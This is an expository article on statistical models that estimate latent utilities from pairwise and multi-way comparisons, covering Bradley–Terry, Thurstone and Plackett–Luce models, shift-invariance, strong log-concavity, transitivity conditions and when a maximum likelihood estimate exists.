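# Shift-invariant choice functions and strong log-concavity in the estimation of latent utilities from comparisons

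## Comparisons, hidden utilities and the choice function

Estimating latent utilities from comparisons is a problem in statistics. People choose, inconsistently, between two or more options at a time, and a statistician tries to infer from their choices a number for each option that represents how good, heavy, old or relevant it is. Psychologists began studying the problem in the 1920s, and descendants of their models are now used to rate chess players and mark school work.

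Much of the theory rests on two assumptions about how utilities determine choice probabilities. Under shift-invariance, adding the same constant to every utility leaves all choice probabilities unchanged, so comparisons can reveal the utilities only up to an added constant. Under strong log-concavity, the negative logarithm of the choice probability curves upward by at least a fixed amount, which makes it possible to work out how fast the estimates improve as comparisons are added.

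The same models have recently become common in machine learning. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes two uses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training language models on people's preferences, developers fit a reward function to human judgments about which of two answers to the same prompt is better. In rankings of language models, the items are the language models, and each comparison records which one's answer a judge preferred.

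### Why ask for comparisons

The obvious alternative to comparisons is to ask each judge for a numerical score. Scores seem to contain everything comparisons do, and more. Checking which of two scores is larger gives a comparison, and a score can fall anywhere from 0 to 100, while a choice between two items carries at most one bit.

Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, tested this reasoning on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They recruited 100 workers for each of seven tasks, which included guessing ages from photographs and counting spelling mistakes. Workers were randomly assigned either to give numbers or to choose between pairs. The researchers then converted the numbers into choices and counted the errors. Direct choices had a lower error rate than converted numbers in six of the seven tasks, with 6%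 against 17% for the sizes of circles, 13% against 17% for ages, and 40% against 42% for spelling. For advertising taglines, direct choices had the higher rate, 44% against 42%, but taglines have no right answer, so "error" there meant disagreement between workers. Choosing was faster in all seven tasks, with a median of 31 seconds against 70 for ages. Shah and colleagues suggest that people do not compare two things by scoring each and subtracting.

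Fewer errors per answer need not mean better estimates, because a choice carries less information than a score. The same researchers therefore estimated the underlying quantities for three of the tasks, pooling the answers of five workers at a time. Choices gave about half the squared error of scores for distances between cities (0.168 against 0.330 per item, on a normalised scale) and a somewhat lower error than scores for the pitch of piano notes (0.444 against 0.508). For spelling, where the raw error rates had been closest, scores gave a slightly lower error.

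Judges also differ in how they use a scale, so one expert's 4 can be another's 3. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had the same experts judge the same 150 Chinese paintings by scoring them from 1 to 5 and by choosing between pairs. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement between rankings that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for the rankings built from choices and 0.697 for those built from scores. The experts had made many more choices than ratings (45,900 against 3,750), but the rankings built from choices still agreed more when Zhao and colleagues equalised the number of judgments.

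Comparisons don't reveal the absolute level of utilities. An expert who prefers one painting to another has not said whether either is any good. Zhao and colleagues restored the level with "anchors", paintings on whose scores the experts largely agreed. Goldberger and Rudi (2026) state in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* that ratings carry information about the average utility of the items, while comparisons carry none. This does no harm when picking the best few items, since shifting all utilities by the same amount doesn't change their order.

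### From hidden utilities to choice probabilities

The idea of a hidden number behind a choice goes back to the Chicago psychologist Louis Thurstone. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), he started from the fact that one observer, shown the same pair on different occasions, gives different answers. He supposed that each item produces an impression that fluctuates around a typical value, and that the observer picks whichever impression is stronger at that moment. He called the scale on which these values lie "at best an artificial construct".

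An item's typical value is now called its latent utility, the unobserved number that stands for the item's quality. Item j has utility w_j, and w is the vector of utilities for all d items. In the Mechanical Turk tasks the utility was an age or a distance, so "utility" need not mean pleasure or money.

Giving every pair of items its own win probability takes 4,950 numbers for 100 items, while giving each item a utility takes only 100. Utilities also let a comparison change the estimates for items that were not part of it. In an example from Goldberger and Rudi, A beats B, C beats D, and then B beats C. The last result raises the estimate for A and lowers the estimate for D. However, utilities cannot reproduce circular preferences, which Fang and colleagues illustrate with Rock–Paper–Scissors.

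To get from utilities to probabilities one needs a choice function, F. In the pairwise setting of Shah and colleagues,

P(a beats b) = F((w_a − w_b) / σ).

The noise scale σ, which the analyst takes as known, measures the randomness in choices in units of utility. A given difference in utility makes choices more predictable when σ is smaller. The quantity in the outer brackets, the difference in utility divided by σ, is the utility gap t. Statisticians call any model of this form with a known F a generalized Thurstone model.

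Shah and colleagues also require the symmetry

F(t) = 1 − F(−t).

The symmetry holds because "a against b" and "b against a" describe the same comparison, so the two win probabilities must add up to one. At t = 0 this gives F(0) = 1/2, meaning that items with equal utility are equally likely to win. The symmetry fails when position matters, for instance when judges favour whatever they see first or a team plays better at home. An analyst then has to add a term for the advantage.

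The running example has three items, A, B and C, with utilities 1, 0 and −1 and a noise scale of 1. The utility gap is 1 between A and B, 1 between B and C, and 2 between A and C.

### Three standard models

In the Bradley–Terry model, F is the logistic function, Λ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). A's utility is 1 above B's and 2 above C's, so A beats B with probability 0.731 and C with probability 0.881. If the noise scale were 2 instead of 1, A would beat B with probability 0.622.

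Ernst Zermelo published the model in 1929 to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Their version gives each item a positive strength π and sets the probability that a beats b to π_a/(π_a + π_b). Substituting π = e^(w/σ) gives the logistic form. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects arguments that lead to the model. One requires that, given who played whom and how often, the items' win totals contain all the information about their strengths, regardless of which opponents they beat. Only Bradley–Terry satisfies this requirement.

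Thurstone's Case V model takes F to be Φ, the standard normal distribution function. It assumes that the impressions of different items fluctuate independently and with the same standard deviation. Thurstone measured utility in units of that standard deviation, so his formula contains a factor of √2, because the difference of two independent fluctuations has a standard deviation √2 times as large. Here, as in Shah and colleagues, σ measures the noise in the difference, so the factor disappears.

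For the three items, the Thurstone model with σ = 1 gives probabilities of 0.841 for a gap of 1 and 0.977 for a gap of 2, compared with 0.731 and 0.881 under Bradley–Terry. Most of the difference comes from scale, because the standard logistic distribution is wider than the standard normal. With σ = 1.7, the Thurstone probabilities are 0.722 and 0.880, close to the Bradley–Terry values. Hamilton and colleagues report that the two fitted models usually look very similar in practice.

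The Plackett–Luce model covers choice among several options. Duncan Luce derived the choice rule from an axiom in 1959, and Robin Plackett applied it to whole rankings in 1975. The probability of choosing an item is proportional to e^(w/σ), so a judge who sees A, B and C together picks A with probability 0.665, B with 0.245 and C with 0.090. With two options, the rule reduces to Bradley–Terry. Fang and colleagues describe an interpretation close to Thurstone's, in which independent noise is added to each utility and the judge picks the item with the largest sum. The noise has to follow the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve that arises as the limit for the largest of many random draws.

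### The likelihood and its curvature

Suppose there are n comparisons. In comparison i, item a_i meets item b_i. Let y_i be 1 if a_i wins and −1 if b_i wins, and let t_i be the utility gap (w_(a_i) − w_(b_i))/σ. Thanks to the symmetry of F, the probability of the outcome that actually occurred is F(y_i t_i) in either case. If the comparisons are independent once the utilities are given, the probability of the whole record is the product of these terms. Taking logarithms, changing the sign and averaging gives the negative log-likelihood,

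ℓ(w) = −(1/n) Σ_i log F(y_i t_i).

Each comparison adds a penalty, which is small when the model assigned a high probability to the actual outcome. Under Bradley–Terry, with the true utilities of the example, the penalty is −log 0.731 = 0.313 if A beats B and 1.313 if B beats A.

The maximum likelihood estimate (MLE) is the w that minimizes ℓ(w). With two items, if A beats B in 73 of 100 comparisons, the estimated Bradley–Terry gap is log(0.73/0.27) ≈ 0.995, which gives A a winning probability of exactly 0.73. With more items, the MLE has to be found numerically, but each item's expected number of wins under the MLE still equals its actual number of wins.

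How far to trust the estimate depends on how steeply ℓ rises as w moves away from the minimizer of ℓ. If it rises steeply, even utilities slightly different from the best ones fit the data clearly worse, whereas if it stays almost flat, many different utilities fit almost equally well.

Both shapes occur in the two-item case. For the pair with 73% wins, increasing the gap by half a unit above its best value raises ℓ by 0.023. For a pair in which the stronger item wins 99.3% of the time, the best gap is 4.95. The same increase then raises ℓ by only 0.0007, about a thirtieth as much, so lopsided results constrain the size of the gap only weakly.

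Curvature, the second derivative, measures this sharpness. With several utilities there is a second derivative for every pair of them, and the matrix that holds them all is the Hessian. For a direction v in which one might change the utilities, the number vᵀHv gives the curvature along it. Suppose judges compare each pair of the three example items equally often. Under Bradley–Terry a pair with gap t contributes Λ(t)(1 − Λ(t)), which is 0.197 for a gap of 1 and 0.105 for a gap of 2, and each pair accounts for a third of the data. The Hessian at the true utilities is then:

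| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1005 | −0.0655 | −0.0350 |
| B | −0.0655 | 0.1311 | −0.0655 |
| C | −0.0350 | −0.0655 | 0.1005 |

Raising A's utility alone gives a curvature of 0.1005. Raising B's alone gives a slightly higher curvature, because both of B's comparisons are close. Raising all three utilities by the same amount gives a curvature equal to the sum of all nine entries of the matrix, which is zero apart from rounding. The loss stays constant in that direction.

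### The two assumptions together

All three models are shift-invariant, meaning they use only the differences between utilities. Utilities of 1, 0 and −1 therefore predict exactly the same choices as 101, 100 and 99. No number of comparisons can distinguish the two lists, so the analyst has to fix the overall level by convention, usually by making the utilities sum to zero.

Strong log-concavity concerns changes in the utilities relative to one another. A function is log-concave if its logarithm never bends upward, and strongly log-concave if the logarithm bends downward by at least a minimum amount, the constant γ. That minimum can usually hold only on a limited range. In the Bradley–Terry model, the curvature shrinks towards zero as the gap grows, as the 99.3% contest suggests. Shah and colleagues therefore assume a bound B on the size of any utility, so that no gap exceeds 2B/σ. In the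 example, B can be 1, and the gaps that matter run from −2 to 2.

*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014), by the same six researchers, Nihar Shah, Sivaraman Balakrishnan, Joseph Bradley, Abhay Parekh, Kannan Ramchandran and Martin Wainwright, derived separate error bounds for the Thurstone and Bradley–Terry models and left the general case for later. Their 2015 paper replaced these separate treatments with a single one for any known, symmetric F that is strongly log-concave on the permitted range. They did not need to list shift-invariance as a condition for pairs, because F takes only the difference between two utilities. They did need to list it when they extended the analysis to choices among several options, where F takes all the utilities at once. For that case, the 2015 paper and its journal version (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2016) both state shift-invariance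 and strong log-concavity as conditions, with Plackett–Luce as the worked example of a model that satisfies them.

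## When choice depends only on utility differences

Let a function G(w_a, w_b) turn the utilities of two items into the probability that a beats b, and let the same G apply to every pair. G is shift-invariant if, for every constant c,

G(w_a + c, w_b + c) = G(w_a, w_b).

Setting c = −w_b turns the left-hand side into G(w_a − w_b, 0), so G depends only on the difference between the utilities. For pairs, shift-invariance is therefore equivalent to the difference form F((w_a − w_b)/σ).

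When choice depends only on utility differences, a given difference has the same effect at every level of utility. If judges pick the better of two excellent essays 73% of the time, they also pick the better of two poor essays 73% of the time, provided the difference in utility is the same.

### Where the difference form comes from

Thurstone's fluctuating impressions lead to the difference form. Suppose a judge perceives item a as w_a + ε_a and item b as w_b + ε_b, where the ε terms are random noise, and picks the item with the larger total. The judge picks a when

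ε_b − ε_a < w_a − w_b.

The probability of this event is the distribution function of the noise difference, evaluated at w_a − w_b. If the noise does not depend on the utilities, adding c to both utilities does not change this probability. A single F for all pairs also requires the noise difference to have the same distribution for every pair. Drawing the noise terms independently from one fixed distribution is enough, and it also makes F symmetric, because swapping the two draws does not change the distribution of their difference.

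Adding c to every utility multiplies each of Bradley and Terry's strengths, π = e^(w/σ), by e^(c/σ), so differences between utilities become ratios between strengths. In the running example, A, B and C have strengths 2.718, 1 and 0.368. Adding 1 to each utility multiplies all three strengths by 2.718, and A still beats B with probability 7.389/(7.389 + 2.718) = 0.731. Adding 1 to each strength instead lowers that probability to 3.718/5.718 = 0.650. Shift-invariance therefore depends on the scale, and the analyst has to find one on which it holds.

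### Debreu's quadruple condition

Nobody can observe utilities, so testing shift-invariance requires a condition on the choice probabilities alone. The economist Gérard Debreu built a theorem on one in 1958. Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, call it the quadruple condition. For any four items a, b, c and d,

P(a,b) ≥ P(c,d) exactly when P(a,c) ≥ P(b,d).

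The condition follows from the difference form if F is strictly increasing, because comparing two probabilities then amounts to comparing two utility differences:

P(a,b) ≥ P(c,d)
⇔ w_a − w_b ≥ w_c − w_d
⇔ w_a − w_c ≥ w_b − w_d
⇔ P(a,c) ≥ P(b,d).

The middle step adds w_b − w_c to both sides.

*Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with four cars that violates the quadruple condition. Buyers always choose the car that travels at least 10 kilometres further on a litre of fuel. If the difference is smaller, they choose by comfort, with some noise. The cars travel 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres per litre, and comfort falls in the same order. Car 1 beats car 2 with probability 6/8, and car 3 beats car 4 with probability 5/8. The quadruple condition then requires car 1 to beat car 3 at least as often as car 2 beats car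 4. But car 1 beats car 3 with probability 7/8, while car 2 always beats car 4 because it travels 12 kilometres further. No model that gives each car a single utility and uses an increasing F can therefore reproduce these probabilities.

The derivation requires F to be *strictly* increasing. Ryan (2015), in *Binary Choice Probabilities on Mixture Sets*, describes a model in which the win probability rises with the utility difference but stops rising at 3/4. Two good items can then each beat a poor one exactly 75% of the time, even though one of the good items beats the other more than half the time. The quadruple condition fails, although choice still depends only on utility differences.

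Choices made with certainty cause a similar problem. Davidson and Marschak point out that people always choose six cents over five and a large sum over nothing. If equal probabilities meant equal utility differences, the extra cent would be worth as much as the large sum. They therefore assumed that every probability lies strictly between 0 and 1.

The quadruple condition alone does not guarantee that suitable utilities exist. Debreu's theorem also requires solvability, which means that if a beats b with probability at least q and beats c with probability at most q, then a beats some item e with probability exactly q. Sums of money can meet this requirement because there is always an amount in between, but three paintings generally cannot. When both conditions hold, utilities exist for which a higher probability always goes with a larger utility difference.

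Solvability is sufficient but not necessary, as Ryan shows with another example. Items have utilities between 0 and 1, and even a slightly better item wins more than 75% of the time. The probability of winning still rises with the utility difference, but no item beats another exactly 60% of the time, so solvability fails.

Solvability is of little use for a finite list of items, and Dana Scott showed in 1964 that the quadruple condition alone does not guarantee the difference form for such lists. Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki proved in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility* (2015) that a stronger condition, acyclicity, is equivalent to the difference form when all probabilities are positive.

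Acyclicity constrains any two lists of comparisons that pair the same first-named items with the same second-named items in different ways. The utility differences in the two lists have the same sum, so if any probability in the first list is higher than its counterpart in the second, another must be lower. For example, if football team a does at least as well against c as against d, then team b cannot do better against d than against c. A team that has unusual trouble with one opponent can break this rule.

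### Transitivity and the adding-up rule

Suppose a beats b with probability 0.6 and b beats c with probability 0.8. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) lists three standard requirements for how often a should then beat c:

- Weak stochastic transitivity requires at least 0.5.
- Moderate stochastic transitivity requires at least 0.6, the lower of the two known probabilities.
- Strong stochastic transitivity requires at least 0.8, the higher of the two.

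Every model with an increasing F satisfies strong stochastic transitivity. If a beats b and b beats c at least half the time, both utility gaps are at least zero. The gap between a and c is their sum, so it is at least as large as either one. Because F is increasing, the probability that a beats c is at least as high as each of the other two probabilities.

The converse fails, since the car example satisfies strong transitivity but no difference model fits it. Shah and colleagues also proved that such examples exist for any number of items from four upward, and that the average squared error of the best-fitting difference model need not shrink as the number of items grows. Strong transitivity is equivalent to simple scalability, a looser assumption under which an item's chance of winning rises with its own utility and falls with its rival's, but need not depend only on the difference. *Empirical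 tests of stochastic binary choice models* (2022) reports an experiment on risky choices that supported scalability and rejected the difference form.

Davidson and Marschak proved that, with three items, the difference form requires only strong transitivity, provided the analyst may choose F freely. When F is strictly increasing, this means that if a beats b and b beats c more than half the time, a must beat c more often than a beats b and more often than b beats c. Some increasing F therefore produces probabilities of 0.7 for a over b, 0.7 for b over c and 0.72 for a over c.

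An analyst who assumes a known F gets a much sharper prediction. A strictly increasing F has an inverse, F^(-1), which converts a probability back into a utility gap. Since the gap between items 1 and 3 is the sum of the gaps between 1 and 2 and between 2 and 3,

F^(-1)(p13) = F^(-1)(p12) + F^(-1)(p23).

Under the adding-up rule, the utility gap between items 1 and 3 is the sum of the gaps between 1 and 2 and between 2 and 3. Suppose p12 = p23 = 0.7. In the Bradley–Terry model, F^(-1)(p) is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), so each gap is 0.847. The gap between 1 and 3 is then 1.695, which gives p13 = Λ(1.695) = 0.845. In the Thurstone model, each gap is 0.524, which gives p13 = Φ(1.049) = 0.853.

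A true value of 0.72 would contradict both models, and an experiment could detect a failure of this size with fairly few comparisons. If the analyst knew p12 and p23 exactly, about 40 comparisons of items 1 and 3 would put 0.7 and 0.845 two standard errors apart. Separating the two models' predictions, 0.845 and 0.853, by two standard errors would take about 8,000 comparisons. The models are easier to tell apart when the pairs are lopsided. If p12 = p23 = 0.9, the predictions are 0.988 and 0.995, and about 1,000 comparisons are enough.

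For Bradley–Terry, adding log-odds is the same as multiplying odds, and the rule becomes an equation that Luce studied:

P(a,b) P(b,c) P(c,a) = P(a,c) P(c,b) P(b,a).

*Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon) interprets the two sides as the probabilities of observing a cycle in each direction. For A, B and C, both sides equal 0.064. A single round of three comparisons therefore produces a cycle about 13% of the time even under Bradley–Terry, so one cycle is no evidence against the model.

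### Noise that grows with utility

The pairwise model assumes that each item has one utility and that all pairs share one noise scale and one symmetric function F. Real choices can violate any of these assumptions.

Suppose judges guess which of two jars holds more sweets, and their impression of each jar has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 10% of the true number. They are right 99.7% of the time for jars of 20 and 30 sweets, but only 53% of the time for jars of 1,020 and 1,030, although the difference is still ten. If utility is the number of sweets, choices depend on the level of utility as well as on differences, so shift-invariance fails.

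A modeller can respond by defining utility as the logarithm of the number of sweets. The noise then has a standard deviation of about 0.1 for every jar, and choices again depend almost entirely on utility differences. The estimates now describe ratios between the numbers of sweets in the jars, so working out how many more sweets one jar holds than another also requires the actual number in at least one jar.

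No change of scale can make choice depend only on utility differences when items of equal utility have different amounts of noise. Suppose two chess players have the same average performance of 0, but one is steady (standard deviation 0.5) and the other erratic (standard deviation 2). A third player, with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, beats the steady player 92% of the time but the erratic one only 69% of the time. Yet the steady and erratic players each win half their games against each other, so under the difference form they would have the same utility and the same results against everyone else.

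The covariance probit model, which goes back to Thurstone, allows for this by dividing each utility difference by the standard deviation of the noise in that pair. One can treat the single σ in Case V as a typical value, which works reasonably well when no item is much noisier than the others.

### Similar items and the moderate utility model

Noise can also vary from pair to pair because some pairs are easier to compare. In an example that Luce and Suppes credit to the statistician Leonard Savage, a child cannot decide between a bicycle and a pony. The child then sees a second bicycle, identical except for a bell, and immediately prefers it to the first but still hesitates between it and the pony. Under the difference form, the plain bicycle and the pony have the same utility, so the child should choose the bicycle with the bell equally often over each of them.

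He and Natenzon collect three experiments that found the same pattern. Tversky and Russo asked prison inmates in Michigan which of two rectangles had the larger area. Soltani, De Martino and Camerer had 21 Caltech students choose between lotteries after adjusting two of the lotteries until each student was roughly indifferent between them. Amanda Lea and Michael Ryan let female túngara frogs choose between male calls that differed in speed and attractiveness.

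| Options | a over b | b over c | a over c | Minimum for a over c under strong transitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangles | 85% | 50% | 67% | 85% |
| Lotteries | 95% | 50% | 78% | 95% |
| Frog calls | 63% | 84% | 69% | 84% |

All three cases violate strong transitivity, so no increasing F of utility differences fits them. All three satisfy moderate transitivity.

The psychologist Henry Halff proposed a model for such cases in 1976, the moderate utility model:

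P(a beats b) = F((w_a − w_b) / d(a,b)).

In Halff's model, d(a,b) measures how different the two items are and replaces the common noise scale σ. Adding a constant to every utility still leaves all probabilities unchanged. For the rectangles, with F = Φ, the model fits if the larger rectangle is about 2.4 times as far from the dissimilar rectangle as from the similar one.

The function d must be a distance in the mathematical sense and so satisfy the triangle inequality, d(a,c) ≤ d(a,b) + d(b,c). This implies moderate transitivity. Suppose a is better than b and b is better than c. The utility difference between a and c is the sum of the other two differences, while the distance between them is at most the sum of the other two distances. The ratio of utility difference to distance for a and c is therefore at least the smaller of the other two ratios.

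He and Natenzon's main result is the converse, that the moderate utility model can reproduce any moderately transitive set of choice probabilities over finitely many items. Without the triangle inequality, the formula would fit everything that satisfies weak transitivity. If a beats b and b beats c, each 95% of the time, weak transitivity allows a to beat c only 51% of the time, whereas moderate transitivity requires at least 95%. Moderate transitivity also restricts how the pairs can be ordered from most to least decisive. It allows two thirds of the orderings that weak transitivity allows for three items, and less than one seventeenth for five.

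Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, specify the distance in terms of tradeoffs. In one of their examples, phone plan x costs $11 a month plus $3.45 per gigabyte, plan x′ costs $32 plus $1.60, and plan y costs $10.95 plus $4.45. For someone who uses about 11.35 gigabytes a month, x and x′ cost the same, and both are about $11.30 cheaper than y. If utility depends only on the total bill, x and x′ therefore have the same advantage over y. But x is much easier to recognise as better than y, because its monthly fee is only five cents higher and each gigabyte costs a dollar less, whereas comparing x′ with y requires working out the bill.

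Shubatt and Yang tested their model on choices between goods with several attributes, lotteries, and payments at different dates. When people faced the same problem again, they were 15 percentage points more likely to choose inconsistently in the problems with the hardest tradeoffs than in those with the easiest. Shubatt and Yang found that small differences in value, which would also make people inconsistent, could not fully explain this pattern. Their account of noise improved the predictions of leading models of lottery choice and choice over time by 10 to 22%.

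The main argument for keeping a single σ is simplicity. The moderate utility model has a separate distance for every pair, and He and Natenzon acknowledge that choices among finitely many items do not determine w, d and F uniquely. An analyst therefore has to add assumptions, for instance by computing distances from measured attributes such as prices and fees. The simpler model is also still partly useful when similarity matters, because under moderate utility the better item of any pair still wins more than half the time.

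However, a fitted difference model can still rank items in the wrong order. An item with many slightly inferior near-copies beats them easily, and can end up ranked above a better item that has no near-copies. This risk is greatest when the list contains clusters of similar items.

### Order effects

Suppose a judge reads two equally good essays and prefers the one read first 60% of the time. The symmetric model cannot describe this judge because it requires F(0) = 1/2. Under Bradley–Terry, being read first adds log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405 to an essay's utility advantage over the other. In the running example, A would beat B with probability 0.803 when read first and 0.644 when read second. If A were always read first, an analyst who ignored the order effect would estimate the gap as 1.405 instead of 1.

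An advantage of this kind breaks the symmetry of F but preserves shift-invariance, because adding a constant to both utilities still leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Instead of adding a term for the advantage, an analyst can show each pair in both orders. Averaging over the two orders gives A a win probability of 0.724, which again depends only on the utility difference and satisfies the symmetry. This removes most of the error in this case, but an analyst who treats the averaged choice function as logistic will still estimate the gap as 0.963, because the function is no longer exactly logistic.

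### Cycles

The difference form rules out systematic cycles like the one in Rock–Paper–Scissors. If a usually beat b, b usually beat c and c usually beat a, all three utility gaps would be positive, but their sum, (w_a − w_b) + (w_b − w_c) + (w_c − w_a), is always zero.

Cycles can arise even if every judge is consistent. Suppose a third of a café's customers rank coffee above tea above juice, a third rank tea above juice above coffee, and a third rank juice above coffee above tea. Coffee then beats tea, tea beats juice and juice beats coffee, each by two thirds to one third. This is the Condorcet paradox. A modeller can avoid it here by estimating separate utilities for each group, though this requires knowing or inferring who belongs to which group.

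Individual judges can also produce systematic cycles. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* attributes these to items that have several relevant aspects, with different aspects dominating different comparisons. Someone might choose between two flats by rent when the rents are far apart and by location otherwise. When the items have a true order, as with ages or distances, cycles point to error, and some researchers use them to check how reliable an expert is.

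*Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) allows for cycles by no longer describing each item with a single number. The argument for keeping a single number is that it lets an analyst predict comparisons that nobody has made. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) points out that if each pair has its own unrestricted probability, the estimate for a pair is the fraction of its comparisons that each item won, and data on other pairs provide no basis for predicting the result for a new pair.

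## Which utilities comparison data can determine

Judges' choices may not determine the utilities, even if the judges choose exactly as a difference model assumes. If several utility vectors imply the same choice probabilities, no amount of data can distinguish them, and the utilities are not identifiable. A finite set of choices can also have no best-fitting utility vector, or more than one. Log-concavity has a different role in each of these problems.

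### The level and unit of utility

Comparisons leave the level of the utilities open. Instead of making the utilities sum to zero, as Shah and colleagues do, an analyst can fix the level by giving one reference item a utility of zero. Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022), in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, consider every constraint of the form

α_1 w_1 + … + α_d w_d = 0

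and show that it fixes the level exactly when the α's do not add up to zero. The constraint w_A − w_B = 0 fails, for example, because it still holds after a constant is added to both utilities.

The choice of constraint affects the reported uncertainty. Wu and colleagues proved that the sum-to-zero constraint gives the smallest total variance of the estimated utilities. In the running example, with 100 Bradley–Terry comparisons of each pair, the total is about 0.042 under that constraint, 0.075 with B as the reference item and 0.087 with A as the reference item. The data are equally informative in all three cases, and the estimated difference between A and B has a variance of 0.038 in each. But uncertainty about a reference item carries over to the estimates of all the others, which is especially a problem when judges have rarely compared that item.

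The unit of utility needs fixing too. Because F takes only differences divided by σ, utilities of 2, 0 and −2 with a noise scale of 2 imply the same choice probabilities as 1, 0 and −1 with a noise scale of 1. Comparisons therefore determine only w/σ, unless the analyst knows σ or sets the unit another way. *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (Chen and Liu, 2026) can estimate a person's utility for money together with the noise scale because it fixes the utility of the smallest outcome at 0 and that of the largest at 1, which sets both the level and the unit.

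### From probabilities to utilities

If the analyst knows σ and F, and F is strictly increasing, the adding-up rule gives the utility gap even for pairs that nobody has compared. In the running example, A beats B with probability 0.731, and B beats C with the same probability. Under Bradley–Terry, each of these probabilities corresponds to a utility gap of 1, so A's utility is 2 above C's. The sum-to-zero constraint then gives A, B and C utilities of 1, 0 and −1.

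The same reasoning works for any number of items if the comparison graph is connected. This graph has a node for each item and an edge between any two items that judges have compared. It is connected if a chain of edges links every item to every other, so that the analyst can add up the gaps along the chain. If the graph is not connected, each separate piece has its own free constant, and the data contain no information about how items in different pieces compare.

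None of this requires log-concavity. Take the distribution function of the Cauchy distribution, a bell curve with very heavy tails:

F(t) = 1/2 + arctan(t)/π.

In the Cauchy model, a win probability of 0.75 corresponds to a gap of exactly 1, and every other probability between 0 and 1 also corresponds to a single gap. The model is not log-concave on the range from −2 to 2 that the running example needs, because −log F curves downward for gaps below about −0.43. Identification therefore does not require log-concavity, but it does require that F have no flat stretches. In Ryan's model, the win probability stops rising at 3/4, so an item that wins 75% of the time could be ahead by a little or a lot.

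Strong log-concavity is sufficient, however, because it rules out flat stretches when F also satisfies the symmetry F(t) = 1 − F(−t). Differentiating the symmetry gives

F′(t) = F′(−t),

so F has the same slope at t and at −t. Strong log-concavity means that the slope of log F, which is F′/F, strictly decreases across the permitted range. Now suppose F′ were zero at some gap s.

- If s is not 0, then F′ is also zero at −s. But F′/F is strictly decreasing and cannot be zero at two different points.
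- If s is 0, then F′/F is positive for negative gaps and negative for positive gaps. Since F itself is positive, F′ has opposite signs at t and −t, which contradicts the symmetry.

F′ is therefore never zero. It is also continuous, because log F has a second derivative, so it keeps the same sign throughout the range.

The argument doesn't determine whether F increases or decreases. The function Λ(−t) is symmetric in the required sense and exactly as log-concave as Λ(t), but it makes the worse item win more often, so the analyst has to assume that F increases. The argument also needs the symmetry. The function e^(−t²/2)/2 is strongly log-concave with γ = 1, but it takes the same value at gaps of 1 and −1.

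Even if no difference model fits the true choice probabilities exactly, one vector of utilities can still fit them best. Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, define the best fit as the minimiser of the negative log-likelihood, with the true probabilities in place of observed frequencies. They prove that exactly one vector of utilities summing to zero minimises this function, assuming a connected graph, probabilities bounded away from 0 and 1, a bound on the range of the utilities, and a strongly log-concave F with bounded slope.

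If the model is correct, that vector is the true w. The reason is that when an event has probability p and a model gives it probability q, the expected penalty

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

is smallest at q = p. If the model is wrong, the minimiser is a compromise. An earlier example had win probabilities of 0.7 for a over b, 0.7 for b over c and 0.72 for a over c, which no Bradley–Terry model can reproduce. With equal weight on each pair, the best Bradley–Terry utilities are 0.61, 0 and −0.61, which imply probabilities of 0.65, 0.65 and 0.77. More data would make this estimate more precise, but would not remove the mismatch.

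### When a best fit exists

In a finite sample, an observed frequency can be 0 or 1 even if the true probability is neither. If A beats B in all ten of their comparisons, the Bradley–Terry loss is log(1 + e^(−t)), where t is the gap between their utilities. The loss keeps falling towards zero as t grows, so no finite t minimises it and there is no MLE.

Groups of items can cause the same problem. One can detect it by drawing an arrow from the winner to the loser of every comparison, which turns the comparison graph into a win graph. In 1957 Lester Ford showed that the Bradley–Terry model has a unique MLE exactly when, however one divides the items into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. Ernst Zermelo had reached a similar result in 1929. Ford's condition is equivalent to strong connectivity of the win graph, which means that one can get from any item to any other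 by following the arrows.

*MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models* (Hunter, 2004) explains why the estimate does not exist if one group of items wins every comparison with the other. Doubling the strength of every item in the winning group adds 0.693σ to each of their utilities. This leaves all probabilities within each group unchanged and makes every observed result between the groups more probable. Each further doubling improves the fit again, so no set of strengths fits best.

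If the win graph is strongly connected, spreading the utilities too far apart makes the fit worse. When the items are ordered by utility, a very large total spread means a wide gap between some pair of neighbours. Because the graph is strongly connected, some item below this gap has beaten some item above it, and the penalty for that upset grows without limit as the gap widens. It eventually exceeds n log 2, the total penalty for all n results when every utility is zero. The search can therefore ignore utilities beyond a certain distance, and a continuous loss always has a minimum on the closed and bounded region that remains.

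This argument uses the continuity of F and the fact that F approaches zero for very negative gaps, but not log-concavity. Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia (2020), in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, prove the general statement. For a continuous, strictly increasing F, an MLE exists if and only if every connected piece of the comparison graph is strongly connected as a win graph. A few possible records for the three items show how existence and uniqueness come apart in the Bradley–Terry model:

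| Record | Does an MLE exist? | Is it unique once utilities sum to zero? |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B once, B beats C once, C beats A once | Yes, with all utilities equal | Yes |
| A beats B in 7 of 10, nobody compares C | Yes | No, C can have any utility |
| A beats B and C every time, B and C each win some | No | – |

If A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, the maximum likelihood estimate (MLE) exists even though no two items have each beaten the other. If A is unbeaten, there is no MLE, however many times B and C have been compared.

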